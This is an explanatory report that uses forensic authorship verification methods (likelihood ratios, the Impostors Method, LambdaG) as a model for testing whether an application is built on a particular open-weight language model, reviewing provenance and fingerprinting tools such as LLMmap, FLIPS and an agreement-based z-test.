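# Authorship verification as a model for testing whether an application is built on a given open-weight language model

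## What does it mean for an application to be built on an open-weight model?

Authorship verification is the task of deciding whether one named person wrote a disputed text. Forensic linguists, who analyse language as evidence for courts and investigators, compare the text with writings known to be that person's and allow for the possibility that somebody else wrote it. A similar problem now arises when a company sells a chatbot or writing assistant and someone suspects that a particular freely downloadable language model produces its answers. The company may deny this or not disclose what it uses. An outsider can usually only type questions into the product and read the answers.

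Whether the linguists' methods help in such a case depends on the exact suspicion. Defining it takes some work, because a product contains more than a model and one model can be related to another in several ways.

### Models, weights and applications

A language model is a program that takes in text and returns a probability for each possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. After the words "To be or not to", an example from Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena's *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025), many models would predict "be". After a less familiar opening the probability spreads over many tokens, and models differ in how they spread it. To write a whole answer, the software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a complete text is therefore a product, with each token conditional on everything before it:

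p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

In the last step of its calculation, a language model uses a list of numbers representing the text so far to compute one score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing each result by their sum (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025, *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models*). The software can either always take the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding, or draw one at random according to the probabilities.

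The model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that determine this calculation, and training adjusts them. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The files can be very large. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives the size of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot, as 1.56 terabytes. The developer of an open-weight model may not release its training data and may restrict how the model is used. Google noted in *Building Open Models Responsibly in the Gemini Era* (2024), which announced the Gemma models, that terms of use and redistribution vary between "open" models.

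The same weights can produce quite different text in different applications, because other parts of an application usually affect the output too. The operator writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's question. A retrieval system may look up documents and add them to the input, and filters may block or rewrite an answer before the user sees it. The operator also chooses sampling settings such as temperature, a number T by which the software divides every score before applying softmax. If there were only two tokens, with scores of 2 and 1, the higher-scoring one would have a probability of 73% at T = 1, 88% at T = 0.5 and 62% at T = 2.

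In *LLMmap*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) write this as o ~ s(LLMᵥ(q)), where the answer o to a query q is a random draw that depends on the model version v and on everything wrapped around it, s. An outsider knows neither v nor s. *API-TAIL* (2026), a method for checking whether a paid service delivers the model it advertises, reports that honest providers usually don't publish their choices of temperature, cutoffs that exclude improbable tokens, repetition penalties, default system prompts and numerical precision, so an undocumented s is not a sign of bad faith. The same team had earlier found that one developer's own service applied a substantial penalty to tokens that had already appeared.

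A product may also contain several models. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card* describes a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for harder ones, a router that picks between them, and smaller versions that take over once a user reaches a usage limit. An operator could mix models of different origin in the same way. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) distinguishes substitution, where a provider replaces the advertised model on every request, from dilution, where it does so on only a fraction of them. An application may therefore use the suspected model for only some of its answers, such as one in ten.

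Asking an application what it is gives only weak evidence of which model it is built on. When Pasquini and colleagues asked various models what they were, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini answered GPT-4, and Alibaba's Qwen2-7B-Instruct named DeepMind. An operator can also use the system prompt to make the model give any name.

### How one model comes from another

Derivation here means making a model from another model's parameters. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, gave this rule to the annotators who traced the ancestry of heavily downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing them. A model counts as derived if it starts from another model's weights and is then trained further, merged or quantised, but not if it only shares the other model's architecture or code.

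Fine-tuning is the most common way to build on an open-weight model. The developer trains the existing model further so that the answers in a new, usually small, set of examples become more probable. Some methods adjust every parameter, while others, such as LoRA, train a small add-on and leave the original parameters unchanged. Continued pretraining uses a much larger body of running text, often from one field or language, and can change the model more.

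Merging combines the parameters of two or more models, typically fine-tunes of a common base. In one standard recipe the merged weights are

W = B + λ₁(W₁ − B) + λ₂(W₂ − B) + …

where B is the base, each difference is the change that one fine-tune made to it, and the λs set the proportions. A merged model has several parents, so it can be a derivative of M and of a competitor's model at once.

Quantisation stores a model's parameters with fewer digits to save memory, and changes their values very little. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, sampled weights from Mistral-7B and a quantised copy of it, and found a cosine similarity of 0.998 (1 means that the two sets of weights point in exactly the same direction). The similarity with an unrelated model of the same shape was 0.003.

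Developers often chain these steps. In Longpre and colleagues' annotated sample, which covers June 2020 to August 2025, supervised fine-tunes accounted for 21% of downloads, models with continued pretraining for 16%, quantised models for 4%, and models that had gone through at least two rounds of derivation for 7%. The resulting family trees are large and poorly documented. Hugging Face has a field for naming a model's parent, but the field is optional and nobody verifies the entries. Bin Adil and Aamir cite a measurement that more than 60% of models on Hugging Face document no parentage.

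Distillation is different because the developer trains a model on another model's outputs, for instance on a million of its answers, and does not need access to its parameters. The student model may write much like the teacher, but examining the student's weights will not reveal the connection, so Bin Adil and Aamir declare distillation out of scope for their tool.

Unrelated models can also resemble each other. Developers train on overlapping collections of web text, and Nikolić and colleagues warn that models with similar training data may behave alike even though neither comes from the other. A shared architecture doesn't show that one model comes from another either. OpenLLaMA has the same layer shapes as Meta's Llama, but its developers trained it independently, so Bin Adil and Aamir put it in their reference database as a deliberately hard case.

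### Who wants to know

Licensors have an obvious interest in whether an application is built on their model, and there have already been public disputes over undisclosed base models. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2, as Willison quotes it, requires any product with more than 100 million monthly users or 20 million dollars in monthly revenue to display the name "Kimi K2" prominently. Anyone can check whether a product displays the name, but its absence is a breach only if the product uses the model. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, studied 1.86 million models and found that stated licences tend to drift from restrictive towards permissive or copyleft terms as new models are derived from existing ones. The licence on a distant descendant is therefore weak evidence of what its ancestor's owner allowed.

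Customers have other reasons to ask which model an application is built on. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) points out that a firm that pays a contractor to fine-tune a specified model often gets back only an online service, so it cannot directly check that the contractor started from that model. The US government, a customer with unusual leverage, has drafted a purchasing rule that makes a model's origin matter. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, the revised draft clause would have contractors maximise their use of models that US companies develop, manage and operate. It would allow incidental foreign components, including open-source ones, if they bring no security or foreign-control risk. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson,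 Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) explains that the duties would apply throughout the supply chain, including to developers and service providers who did not sign the main contract. It would be hard to call a model incidental if it writes every answer, and *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent US developers now build products on Chinese open models.

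Under European regulation, a company's duties depend partly on where its model came from. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the AI Act, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, and even then it must document only the modification. A company that trains such a model from scratch has all of a provider's duties. The Commission's interpretation is not legally binding, but it has been the basis for enforcement, including fines, since August 2026.

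Finally, a security team that learns of a weakness in one model will want a list of every product built on it, because those products may share the weakness. Ogawa and colleagues cite evidence that hostile prompts tuned against a base model work better on its fine-tuned descendants than prompts tuned against unrelated models. Attackers can also use this information. Pasquini and colleagues note that someone who identifies the open model inside a product can download a copy and practice the attack on it.

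### The two hypotheses

Let M be the source model, meaning the open-weight model under suspicion, and call the product under test the suspect application. The two statements to weigh against each other are:

- H₁: for at least some of the answers under examination, the suspect application runs M itself or a model derived from M's parameters.
- H₂: the suspect application runs only models unrelated to M, so that nobody used M's parameters, M's outputs or the parameters of any ancestor of M in making them.

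Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, draw the line in much the same place. For them a suspect model is either the product of further training or quantisation of the base model, or the product of independent training from scratch. That is a workable definition for an experiment, where the researchers choose the models. Real products are messier, because H₁ and H₂ exclude each other without covering every case. "Related to M" can mean any of the following:

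- Same weights. The application runs M unchanged, perhaps behind a long system prompt.
- Descendant. Someone fine-tuned, merged or quantised M, possibly several times over.
- Sibling. M and the suspect's model have the same parent. If M is a chat model that its developer fine-tuned from a base model B, another company can fine-tune B for itself and never download M.
- Distillate. The suspect's model learned from M's outputs.

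Unchanged weights and descendants fall under H₁. Siblings and distillates fall under neither hypothesis, but they may well resemble M more than any unrelated model does. A high similarity score can therefore be strong evidence against H₂ and still leave open whether anyone used M. Ogawa and colleagues add that similarity between outputs is symmetric, so it cannot show which model came first. The application might therefore be running M's parent rather than M.

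How to classify borderline cases depends on who is asking. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, which cover the Gemma models before Gemma 4, count a model trained on Gemma's outputs to perform similarly as a "Model Derivative", so Google would treat a distilled model as a descendant. The license paragraph that Moonshot added for Kimi K2 covers "derivative works" and does not mention distillation. A security team needs to know where a flaw was introduced, because siblings of M may also have a flaw that was already in the base model B, but probably not one introduced when the developer fine-tuned B into M.

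The hypotheses can also swap roles. When a licensor suspects that a company is using M and the company denies it, a false positive is a false accusation, which Bin Adil and Aamir regard as the worst mistake such a tool can make. A customer who has paid for M instead suspects that it is absent. *API-TAIL* therefore starts by assuming that the provider is serving M under some legitimate configuration, and a false accusation in this case means wrongly reporting that M is missing.

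### The parts of an authorship case

With the hypotheses in place, the main elements of an authorship case each have a rough equivalent.

| Authorship case | Model case | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate author | Source model M | H₁ also covers M's descendants, so the candidate is closer to a family than to a person |
| Known writings | Answers that the examiner generates by running M | The supply is practically unlimited |
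| Disputed text | The suspect application's answers | Prompts, filters and routing may have shaped them |
| Relevant population: other people who could have written the text | Comparison models, known to be unrelated to M | Shared training data can make unrelated models alike |

The strength of the evidence depends heavily on the relevant population, which is easy to overlook. Nikolić and colleagues observe that no fixed rate of agreement between two models proves derivation, since unrelated models also sometimes give the same answer. They therefore measure how often the suspect agrees with a set of comparison models ("control models" in their paper) and check whether it agrees with M clearly more often. Similarly, a linguist weighs a phrase shared by the candidate's writing and the disputed text by how many other people use it.

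Two features of the model case have no real human counterpart. One is that the examiner can query the application at will. A linguist mostly has to work with whatever the disputed text contains, whereas someone testing an application can choose probes (queries whose answers help to tell derived models from unrelated ones), repeat each of them many times and put the same ones to M. An audit of 200 requests with *API-TAIL* cost less than 16 US cents in service charges and took a few minutes of computing. However, the operator may cap the number of queries or notice an odd pattern in them.

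The other feature favours the suspected operator, who can alter the "author", in this case the model. People can disguise their writing style, with mixed success, but they cannot quickly retrain themselves. An operator can fine-tune the model again, merge it with another or have a second model reword its answers, and each of these may weaken the resemblance that a test relies on. Nikolić and colleagues evaluated their method mainly against developers who did not know how the test worked, and left deliberate evasion to future work. Routine updates can also change the model, and Ogawa and colleagues list among a customer's worries whether each new version still descends from the model that the vendor originally named. Answers collected a month apart may therefore come from different models.

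## How do forensic linguists test whether one person wrote a text?

Authorship verification relies on people reusing the same patterns of language from one text to the next. *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (Barlow, Nini and Manino, 2026) cites several studies of this habit and adds that the combination of patterns can identify an author. Most of the patterns are unremarkable. In an example from *Grammar as a behavioral biometric* (Nini, Halvani and colleagues, 2026), one academic may habitually write "it is known that" where another writes "it is well established that", and neither is likely to notice.

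Nini and colleagues explain this with a theory from cognitive linguistics. When two words often occur together, a speaker starts to store and produce them as a single chunk. The more often a person has met and used a chunk, the more firmly they store it, so each person has a somewhat different set of chunks. Nearly every English speaker has "of the" as a chunk, but a longer sequence may be routine for one person and rare for everyone else.

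Some linguists are wary of treating style as a fixed property of a person. In *The Idea of Progress in Forensic Authorship Analysis*, Grant (2022) criticizes much forensic work for doing so, although sociolinguists have found that people write differently for different audiences. He cites a study of Twitter in which the features that distinguished men's tweets from women's also identified women whose followers were mostly men. Verification can still work if enough habits persist when the audience or subject changes. Whether they do depends on the kind of text.

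### Similarity and rarity

A shared habit is evidence of authorship only if most other people lack it. Grant describes how the linguist Malcolm Coulthard examined a confession attributed to Derek Bentley, whose murder conviction an English court quashed in 1998. The confession contained the phrase "I then". Coulthard checked this against 1.5 million words of recorded spoken English and found that the general population usually said "then I", whereas "I then" was typical of police language. Jan Svartvik had noticed the same feature in another disputed confession in 1968, but without such a collection of texts he could not tell how unusual it was.

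The likelihood ratio (LR) combines both considerations:

LR = p(evidence | the candidate wrote the text) / p(evidence | somebody else wrote it)

Ishihara, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024), in *Validation in Forensic Text Comparison*, interpret the numerator of the likelihood ratio (LR) as similarity and the denominator as typicality. Suppose a phrase appears in the disputed letter and in half of the candidate's letters. If 1% of other people's letters contain it, the LR for this phrase is 0.5 / 0.01 = 50. If half of other people's letters contain it, the LR is 1 and the match is not evidence for or against the candidate, even though the candidate uses the phrase equally often in both cases.

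### Three families of method

In 2019, Halvani and colleagues sorted verification methods into three families by the data that they use to set their decision threshold.

- Unary methods use only the candidate's known writings. They accept the candidate if the disputed text is similar enough to those writings.
- Binary-intrinsic methods learn from a training set of text pairs, some by the same author and some by different authors. They then decide which kind of pair the case at hand resembles more.
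- Binary-extrinsic methods bring in texts by other people and check whether the disputed text is closer to the candidate's writing than to theirs.

Barlow and colleagues point out that a unary method cannot produce an LR because it has nothing from which to estimate the denominator. It may show that the disputed text is as close to the candidate's letters as those letters are to one another, but not how many other people's letters would be just as close to the disputed text.

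COAV, a binary-intrinsic method, uses file compression. A compression program saves space by exploiting repeated patterns, so two texts that share many patterns should shrink more when joined. COAV compresses each text separately and then both together, computes a dissimilarity score from the three file sizes, and compares it with a threshold learned from training pairs. Other binary-intrinsic methods are neural networks, such as LUAR, which its developers trained on Reddit comments from a million users.

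According to a 2016 review cited by Nini and colleagues, binary-extrinsic methods, which use other people's texts for comparison, tend to do best. The test that Nikolić and colleagues devised for language models has the same design but uses comparison models in place of other people's texts.

### The Impostors Method

Koppel and Winter published the best-known binary-extrinsic method in 2014. It works as follows.

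1. Collect texts by "impostors", meaning other people who could plausibly have written the disputed text.
2. Describe every text by how often it contains each of the most frequent character 4-grams (sequences of four characters, counting spaces), with less weight on those that occur in many documents.
3. Pick a random subset of these features. Using only that subset, measure how similar the disputed text is to the candidate's writing and to each impostor's.
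4. If the candidate is closer than every impostor, count the round as a win.
5. Repeat with new random subsets, typically 100 times. The score is the share of rounds that the candidate wins.

Step 3 often uses the Min-Max measure of similarity, which takes the smaller and larger of the two texts' values for each feature, then divides the sum of the smaller values by the sum of the larger ones. Suppose two features have values of 4 and 2 in the disputed text, 3 and 2 in the candidate's writing, and 1 and 5 in an impostor's. The candidate's similarity is (3 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.83 and the impostor's is (1 + 2) / (4 + 5) = 0.33, so the candidate is the closer match in this round.

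The random subsets expose shallow resemblances. A person who resembles the disputed text in only a handful of features will lose rounds when those features are left out, whereas the true author should resemble it in so many ways that the choice of features hardly matters. A candidate who wins 87 rounds out of 100 gets a score of 0.87. This is not an 87% probability of authorship, and a separate calibration step is needed to convert it to an LR.

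Variants of the method won the 2013 and 2014 verification contests at PAN, a long-running series of competitions in text forensics. Koppel and Winter got good results when comparing only two texts, even texts as short as 500 words. They needed fewer impostors when the impostors' texts were of the same genre as the texts being compared, but about 200 texts found by web search could make up for a difference in genre.

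Later experiments by Halvani, reported by Nini and colleagues, found that the method is less accurate when the impostors' texts come from a different genre. On chat logs, it was right 92% of the time when the impostors' texts were also chat logs, 74% when they were blogs, and 54%, which is close to guessing, when they were business emails or academic articles. One plausible reason is that any chat log looks more like another chat log than like a business email, so the candidate's chat logs match the disputed one better than the impostors' texts do, whether or not the candidate wrote it.

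### Masking what a text is about

Another weakness of character 4-grams is that they pick up subject matter as well as style. The sequence "f th" occurs in grammatical phrases like "if the" and "of the", but also in "grief therapy". If the candidate and the anonymous author both write about grief therapy, the method may match them for that reason alone.

Content masking removes most of this information before the comparison starts. The simplest version, TextDistortion, replaces every word outside a list of very common ones with an asterisk. POSNoise, which Halvani and Graner introduced in 2021, keeps a list of grammatical words and phrases, such as "the", "however" and "in contrast", and replaces most other words with a symbol for their part of speech. "I got a new mascara that was impervious to makeup remover" becomes

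I got a ADJECTIVE NOUN that was ADJECTIVE to NOUN NOUN

The masked sentence could be about almost anything, but the order of the grammatical words is intact.

Halvani and Graner found that masking clearly helped when the texts under comparison came from different domains but often hurt when they came from the same one. Subject matter does help to identify people who always write about the same thing, but a forensic expert usually can't assume that the true author is the only person interested in the subject. Halvani and Graner therefore still recommend masking for casework.

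### LambdaG

Nini and colleagues' method, LambdaG, masks the texts and then compares probabilities instead of counting wins. It is also binary-extrinsic, and it relies on a small statistical language model, distantly related to the models this report covers.

The examiner first masks the disputed text, the candidate's known writings and a reference corpus of texts by other people, and splits them all into sentences. The examiner then builds a "grammar model" of the candidate, an n-gram model that estimates the probability of each token from up to nine tokens before it by counting how often the candidate used each sequence.

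Raw counts would give a probability of zero to anything the candidate happened not to write, so the model uses a correction called Kneser-Ney smoothing. Suppose a version of the model looks back only two tokens, and the candidate wrote "so I" four times, followed by "can't" three times and by "was" once. Smoothing subtracts 0.75 from the counts for "can't" and "was", so "can't" keeps (3 − 0.75) / 4 = 0.56 and "was" keeps (1 − 0.75) / 4 = 0.06. The remaining 0.38 is divided among all tokens, including those two, according to how likely they are after "I" alone. That estimate in turn draws on each token's general frequency, and finally on a small equal share for every token.

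The examiner also needs models of other people's writing. LambdaG randomly samples as many sentences from the reference corpus as there are in the candidate's writings, and trains a model on them in the same way. It does this r times. Nini and colleagues found that a single reference model was not enough, but that accuracy levelled off at about r = 30 on most corpora. They used r = 100 for their main results.

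Finally, the method goes through the disputed text token by token. For each token it takes the logarithm of the candidate model's probability divided by a reference model's probability, averages this over the r reference models, and adds up the averages:

λ_G = Σₖ (1/r) Σⱼ log [ P(tₖ | preceding tokens; candidate model) / P(tₖ | preceding tokens; reference model j) ]

Here is a worked example with invented probabilities, only two reference models and logarithms to base 10. The disputed sentence is "However, the plan failed." After masking it reads "However, the NOUN VERB." (The real method also scores a marker for the end of the sentence.)

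| Token | Candidate model | Reference model 1 | Reference model 2 | Average log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| However | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.004 | 0.80 |
| , | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| the | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| NOUN | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.75 | −0.05 |
| VERB | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.125 | −0.20 |
| . | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Sum | | | | 0.68 |

A sum of 0.68 corresponds to a ratio of 10^0.68, or about 4.8. The candidate's model makes the sentence 3 times as probable as the first reference model does and 7.7 times as probable as the second, and 4.8 is the geometric mean of the two. Nearly all of the support comes from opening a sentence with "However". The word "the" contributes nothing because it is about as likely for the candidate as for other people, and the verb counts slightly against the candidate being the author.

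The sum can become very large over a text of several hundred tokens, and Barlow and colleagues warn that it may overstate the evidence when texts are long or repetitive. It has the form of a log LR but, like the Impostors score, it needs calibration before its size can be read as the strength of the evidence.

An advantage over the Impostors Method is that an examiner can see where the score came from. Nini and colleagues colour each token by its contribution to the score, then look up the highlighted sequences in the corpus. In one chat log, the method highlighted "she didn't" at the start of a message. Although "she" occurred 417 times in the corpus, only two other authors used "she didn't", and neither began a message with it, which suggests that the phrase reflects the writer's style rather than the subject matter.

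### How often the methods are right

Nini and colleagues compared LambdaG with seven other methods on twelve collections of English texts, using 10,904 test cases in all. In half of the cases, the two texts had the same author, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions for LambdaG, for the Impostors Method on masked text, and for LUAR on unmasked text.

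| Texts | Average length of disputed text (tokens) | LambdaG | Impostors Method | LUAR, unmasked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat logs | 754 | 95.5 | 92.0 | 95.2 |
| Amazon reviews | 868 | 92.1 | 85.6 | 87.6 |
| Forum posts | 817 | 90.9 | 88.5 | 87.9 |
| Business emails | 882 | 90.6 | 82.3 | 71.9 |
| Blogs | 882 | 89.1 | 82.7 | 90.2 |
| Wikipedia talk pages | 626 | 87.6 | 85.4 | 88.5 |
| Question-and-answer posts | 2,114 | 87.3 | 68.9 | 61.4 |
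| Film reviews | 366 | 79.6 | 77.8 | 82.7 |
| Academic papers | 2,492 | 78.2 | 77.5 | 70.4 |
| Yelp reviews | 167 | 76.5 | 65.0 | 74.6 |
| Travel reviews | 252 | 76.0 | 69.4 | 70.6 |
| News articles | 942 | 70.5 | 67.6 | 81.2 |

LambdaG was the most accurate method on seven collections and the second most accurate on four. Some of the margins could be due to chance. The email collection has only 96 test cases, so the 95% confidence interval for LambdaG's result there is roughly 85% to 96%.

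The false positive rate, which is how often the method attributes texts by two different people to one author, is more relevant to an accusation. The published counts imply that LambdaG's rate ranged from about 4% on chat logs to 25% on Yelp reviews. At a rate of 25%, it would be unwise to accuse anyone without other evidence.

Masking helped LambdaG on every collection, by between half a percentage point and 8 points. Replacing the masked words with part-of-speech labels or with plain asterisks gave similar results, so nearly all of the useful information seems to be in the grammatical words and punctuation. On news articles, masking hurt LUAR, which was right 81% of the time with the original words and 58% with masked ones. This may be because reporters tend to cover the same subjects year after year, so LUAR could identify them partly by subject.

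The question-and-answer posts were paired to test what happens when the topic changes. Each different-author pair came from a forum about statistics, while each same-author pair combined a text from that forum with one from a forum about academic life. A method that relies on topic will therefore tend to label different-author pairs as same-author, and vice versa. LUAR on unmasked text dropped to 61%, while LambdaG still scored 87%.

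A simpler classifier, trained on the differences between the two texts' feature counts, did better still, at 94%. However, its training pairs were constructed the same way as the test pairs, so it could have learned that a change of forum means the same author. Masking should have removed much of that clue, but perhaps not all of it.

Longer texts should make the task easier, since they contain more habits to compare. The table is only weak evidence for this because Nini and colleagues did not vary length alone. The two collections with the shortest disputed texts are among the hardest, but the academic papers are the longest and LambdaG did little better on them. Formal prose leaves less room for individual habits, and the two papers by each academic were on average almost 16 years apart. The news articles had often been edited, so some of their style may not be the reporter's.

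LambdaG also depends on a suitable reference corpus, though apparently less than the Impostors Method does. Nini and colleagues tested it on every collection, using each of the others as the reference. Using Yelp reviews as the reference for Amazon reviews reduced accuracy only slightly. Using academic papers as the reference for chat logs reduced it by 0.27, which is a serious loss, though the method still performed well above chance. Halvani's figures for the Impostors Method come from separate experiments, so the comparison is only suggestive.

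### Testing under the conditions of the case

Accuracy evidently varies so much between kinds of text that no single figure describes a method. Forensic scientists have drawn a general rule from such results. As Ishihara and colleagues state it, a validation experiment should reflect the conditions of the case under investigation and use data relevant to that case. The idea is older than its use for written texts. *Consensus on validation of forensic voice comparison* (Morrison, Enzinger and colleagues, 2021) says that people have been calling for the validation of voice comparison under casework conditions since the 1960s.

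Ishihara and colleagues showed what can go wrong otherwise. They imagined a case in which the disputed text is a review of a beauty product and the candidate's known text is a review of a film or television programme. From a collection of Amazon reviews, each about 700 to 800 words long, they assembled 1,776 same-author and 1,776 different-author pairs with this mismatch. They built equally large sets with two milder mismatches and another with topics chosen at random. Their system counted the 140 most frequent words and punctuation marks in each review and turned the counts into LRs. They measured its error with Cllr, which is 0 for a perfect system and 1 for an uninformative one.

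The average error was 0.78 on pairs that matched the imagined case, 0.66 on pairs that set groceries against mobile phones, 0.53 on home and kitchen goods against electronics, and 0.64 on random topics. An expert who validated the system on any of the other three sets would have overstated its reliability to the court. The random set is perhaps the most instructive, because testing on a broad mixture seems cautious but still understated the error.

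A second experiment used the same test pairs and changed only the background data, the texts from which the system learned what is typical and how to scale its LRs. With background data from the wrong topics, the system separated same-author from different-author pairs about as well as before, but its LRs became unreliable. Measuring only how well the system separated the pairs would not have revealed this problem. In some runs the error rose above 1, which means a court would have been better off without the LRs.

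The history of a technique called CUSUM shows what can happen when a method is used in court before it has been validated. Grant recounts how, in 1991 and 1992, defence teams in Britain and Ireland used it to argue that police officers had inserted sentences into confessions. An analyst plotted two quantities sentence by sentence, typically the sentence length and the number of two- and three-letter words, and treated a divergence between the lines as a sign of a second author. The evidence convinced the Court of Appeal in at least one case. Between 1992 and 1994, at least five studies tested the technique and found it seriously flawed. By 1998, official guidance told prosecutors in England and Wales to avoid all linguistic evidence of authorship, including evidence from methods unrelated to CUSUM. That guidance stood until preparations for a terrorism trial in 2005.

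Experts still disagree about how to validate these methods. Ainsworth and Juola, in *Who Wrote This?* (2019), argue that of the criteria US courts apply to expert evidence, testing validity and measuring error rates best guarantee reliability. Grant would focus on validating the whole protocol an expert follows in a case, starting with whether the question can be answered at all, rather than on validating a system in general.

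His example is the dispute over a $50 billion arbitration award against Russia, in which he and Coulthard criticised the other side's linguists. Those linguists had concluded that an assistant wrote more than half of the award's sections, but their analysis assumed that each section had a single author. In 2020 a Dutch appeal court found that assumption problematic for a text that several people had drafted. An application that sends different questions to different models would raise the same problem.

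Even an expert who accepts the rule may struggle to follow it. Ishihara and colleagues concede that topic is only one of many things that affect how people write, and that nobody has yet established which of them a validation must reproduce. Barlow and colleagues add that comparable texts may be rare or inaccessible when the disputed text is, for example, a threat. The expert then has to choose which mismatches to tolerate, and the opposing expert can attack that choice.

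## Why is testing one candidate model different from naming the most likely one?

Authorship verification tests whether a particular candidate wrote a text, and the answer can always be that somebody else did. Many tools for recognising language models instead do closed-set attribution, which picks the most likely source from a list that is assumed to include the true one. Both tasks can use the same measurements, so people can easily mistake high accuracy at picking from a list for an ability to test a single candidate.

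*Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks* (Wang, 2023) notes that the closed-set assumption, that the true author is among the candidates, often holds but can be impossible to meet, for example with historical documents. It will often fail with open-weight models, because a company can fine-tune one privately and the resulting version won't be on any list of candidates.

### When the true source is missing from the list

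Suppose a classifier is trained to distinguish three models, A, B and C. It scores an application's answers 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. An examiner might report that the application probably runs A.

Suppose another application runs a fourth model, D, and its answers resemble none of the three. The scores might be −8, −9 and −10. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so the probabilities are again 67%, 24% and 9%, and the classifier again names A. The probabilities add up to 100% whether or not the true source is among the three.

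Wang describes a simulated case in which a company wants to know which of 17 people wrote an anonymous review. A classifier that counted function words ranked the true author first with a probability of about 18%, three times what guessing would give. If the author had not been among the 17, the classifier would still have ranked someone first.

Wang mentions letting the classifier abstain when its confidence is low as one remedy. That would not have helped with model D, since A's probability was 67% in both cases. Other researchers train the classifier to answer "none of the alternatives", or use verification, which replaces the multiple-choice question with a separate yes-or-no question about each candidate.

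### How model identifiers cope with unknown models

LLMmap, a tool by Pasquini and colleagues, identifies the exact version of the model behind an application. Its queries are meant to produce answers that differ a lot between versions but change little when the same version runs with another system prompt or temperature. Questions about the model itself often work well, even if the answers are false. For example, each version tends to give a different false date when asked when it was last updated. LLMmap uses a neural network trained to recognise versions from such answers. In closed-set mode, it identified 42 versions with more than 95% accuracy using eight queries.

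LLMmap also has an open-set mode, in which the network learns to give similar signatures (lists of numbers) to answers from the same version and dissimilar ones to answers from different versions. An examiner can compare an application's signature with those in a database and add new models to the database. Accuracy was 91% on models the network had been trained on, but that figure doesn't measure how often the tool would match an unknown model to the wrong signature. Some signature in the database will always be the nearest, so the examiner also needs a rule for when the nearest is too far away to count as a match.

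Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues (2026), in *FLIPS*, tested such a rule on the harder task of trying to identify a model's configuration, including its system prompt, temperature and quantisation, as well as the model itself. Their tool asks for a random sequence of 500 symbols, using only two symbols such as 0 and 1. Language models' sequences deviate from randomness in characteristic ways, and a classifier is trained to recognise 237 configurations of 30 models from these statistical patterns.

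The first version of *FLIPS*, from June 2026, reported 96% accuracy when every configuration was on the list and 90% when some were not. The conference abstract still gives these figures, but the team withdrew them in November because information about the right answers had leaked into the test data. Some statistics cannot be computed for every sequence, and the code filled these gaps with the configuration's average, calculated before the training and test data were separated. Most samples therefore contained a number unique to their configuration, which the classifier could use to identify it. Without the leak, the original method was right 25% of the time with eight queries.

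An improved version is right 77% of the time with 32 queries if every configuration is on the list. LLMmap, which was not designed for this task, reached at most 33%. To test the open-set case, Richardeau and colleagues hid 23 of the 237 configurations at a time. Overall accuracy fell to 66%. The tool flagged only 41% of the samples from hidden configurations as unknown, and only 23% of all the samples it flagged came from hidden configurations.

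Out of 1,000 samples, about 96 would come from hidden configurations. The tool would flag about 172 samples as unknown, 39 of them correctly and 133 wrongly. It would attribute the other 57 hidden samples to configurations that did not produce them.

Most of the hidden configurations were very similar to one on the list. For 91% of the hidden samples, the classifier chose a configuration that differed from the true one in a single attribute, such as the system prompt. Detection was considerably better when every hidden configuration differed from all the listed ones in at least two attributes.

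Confusing two configurations of M would be harmless for someone who suspects a derivative of M, and the tool rarely misidentified the underlying model in the closed-set test. However, hiding configurations at random usually left other configurations of the same model on the list, so the experiment provides little evidence about applications that run an entirely unfamiliar model.

### Testing one suspected parent

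The test by Nikolić and colleagues is closer to verification because it can check a single suspected parent model and reject it.

1. Collect a set of T short unfinished sentences, such as "The surgeon prepared the instruments for a delicate". Avoid those with an obvious next word.
2. Give each of them to the suspect, to M and to every comparison model, and record the first token of each answer.
3. Calculate μ, the share of prompts on which the suspect and M give the same token. Calculate the same share, μᵢ, for the suspect and each comparison model i.
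4. For each comparison model, test whether μ exceeds μᵢ by more than the luck of the prompt selection would explain.
5. Declare the suspect derived from M only if M wins every one of these comparisons.

Step 4 uses a z-test, a standard way to compare two proportions:

z = (μ − μᵢ) / √(2p(1 − p) / T)

where p is the average of μ and μᵢ. Suppose that T is 1,000, that the suspect agrees with M on 48% of prompts, and that it agrees with three comparison models on 41%, 36% and 33%. For the closest comparison model, z is 3.15. If the suspect really agreed equally often with both models, a gap this large in M's favour would occur with a probability of about 0.0008, which is the p-value. The p-values for the other two comparison models are far smaller.

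Each added comparison raises the chance of a win by luck, so the test uses the Holm–Bonferroni correction. With three comparison models, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.05/3, the next at most 0.05/2 and the largest at most 0.05. All three p-values meet these thresholds here. With only 100 prompts, the same seven-point gap would give a z of 1.0, and M would fail.

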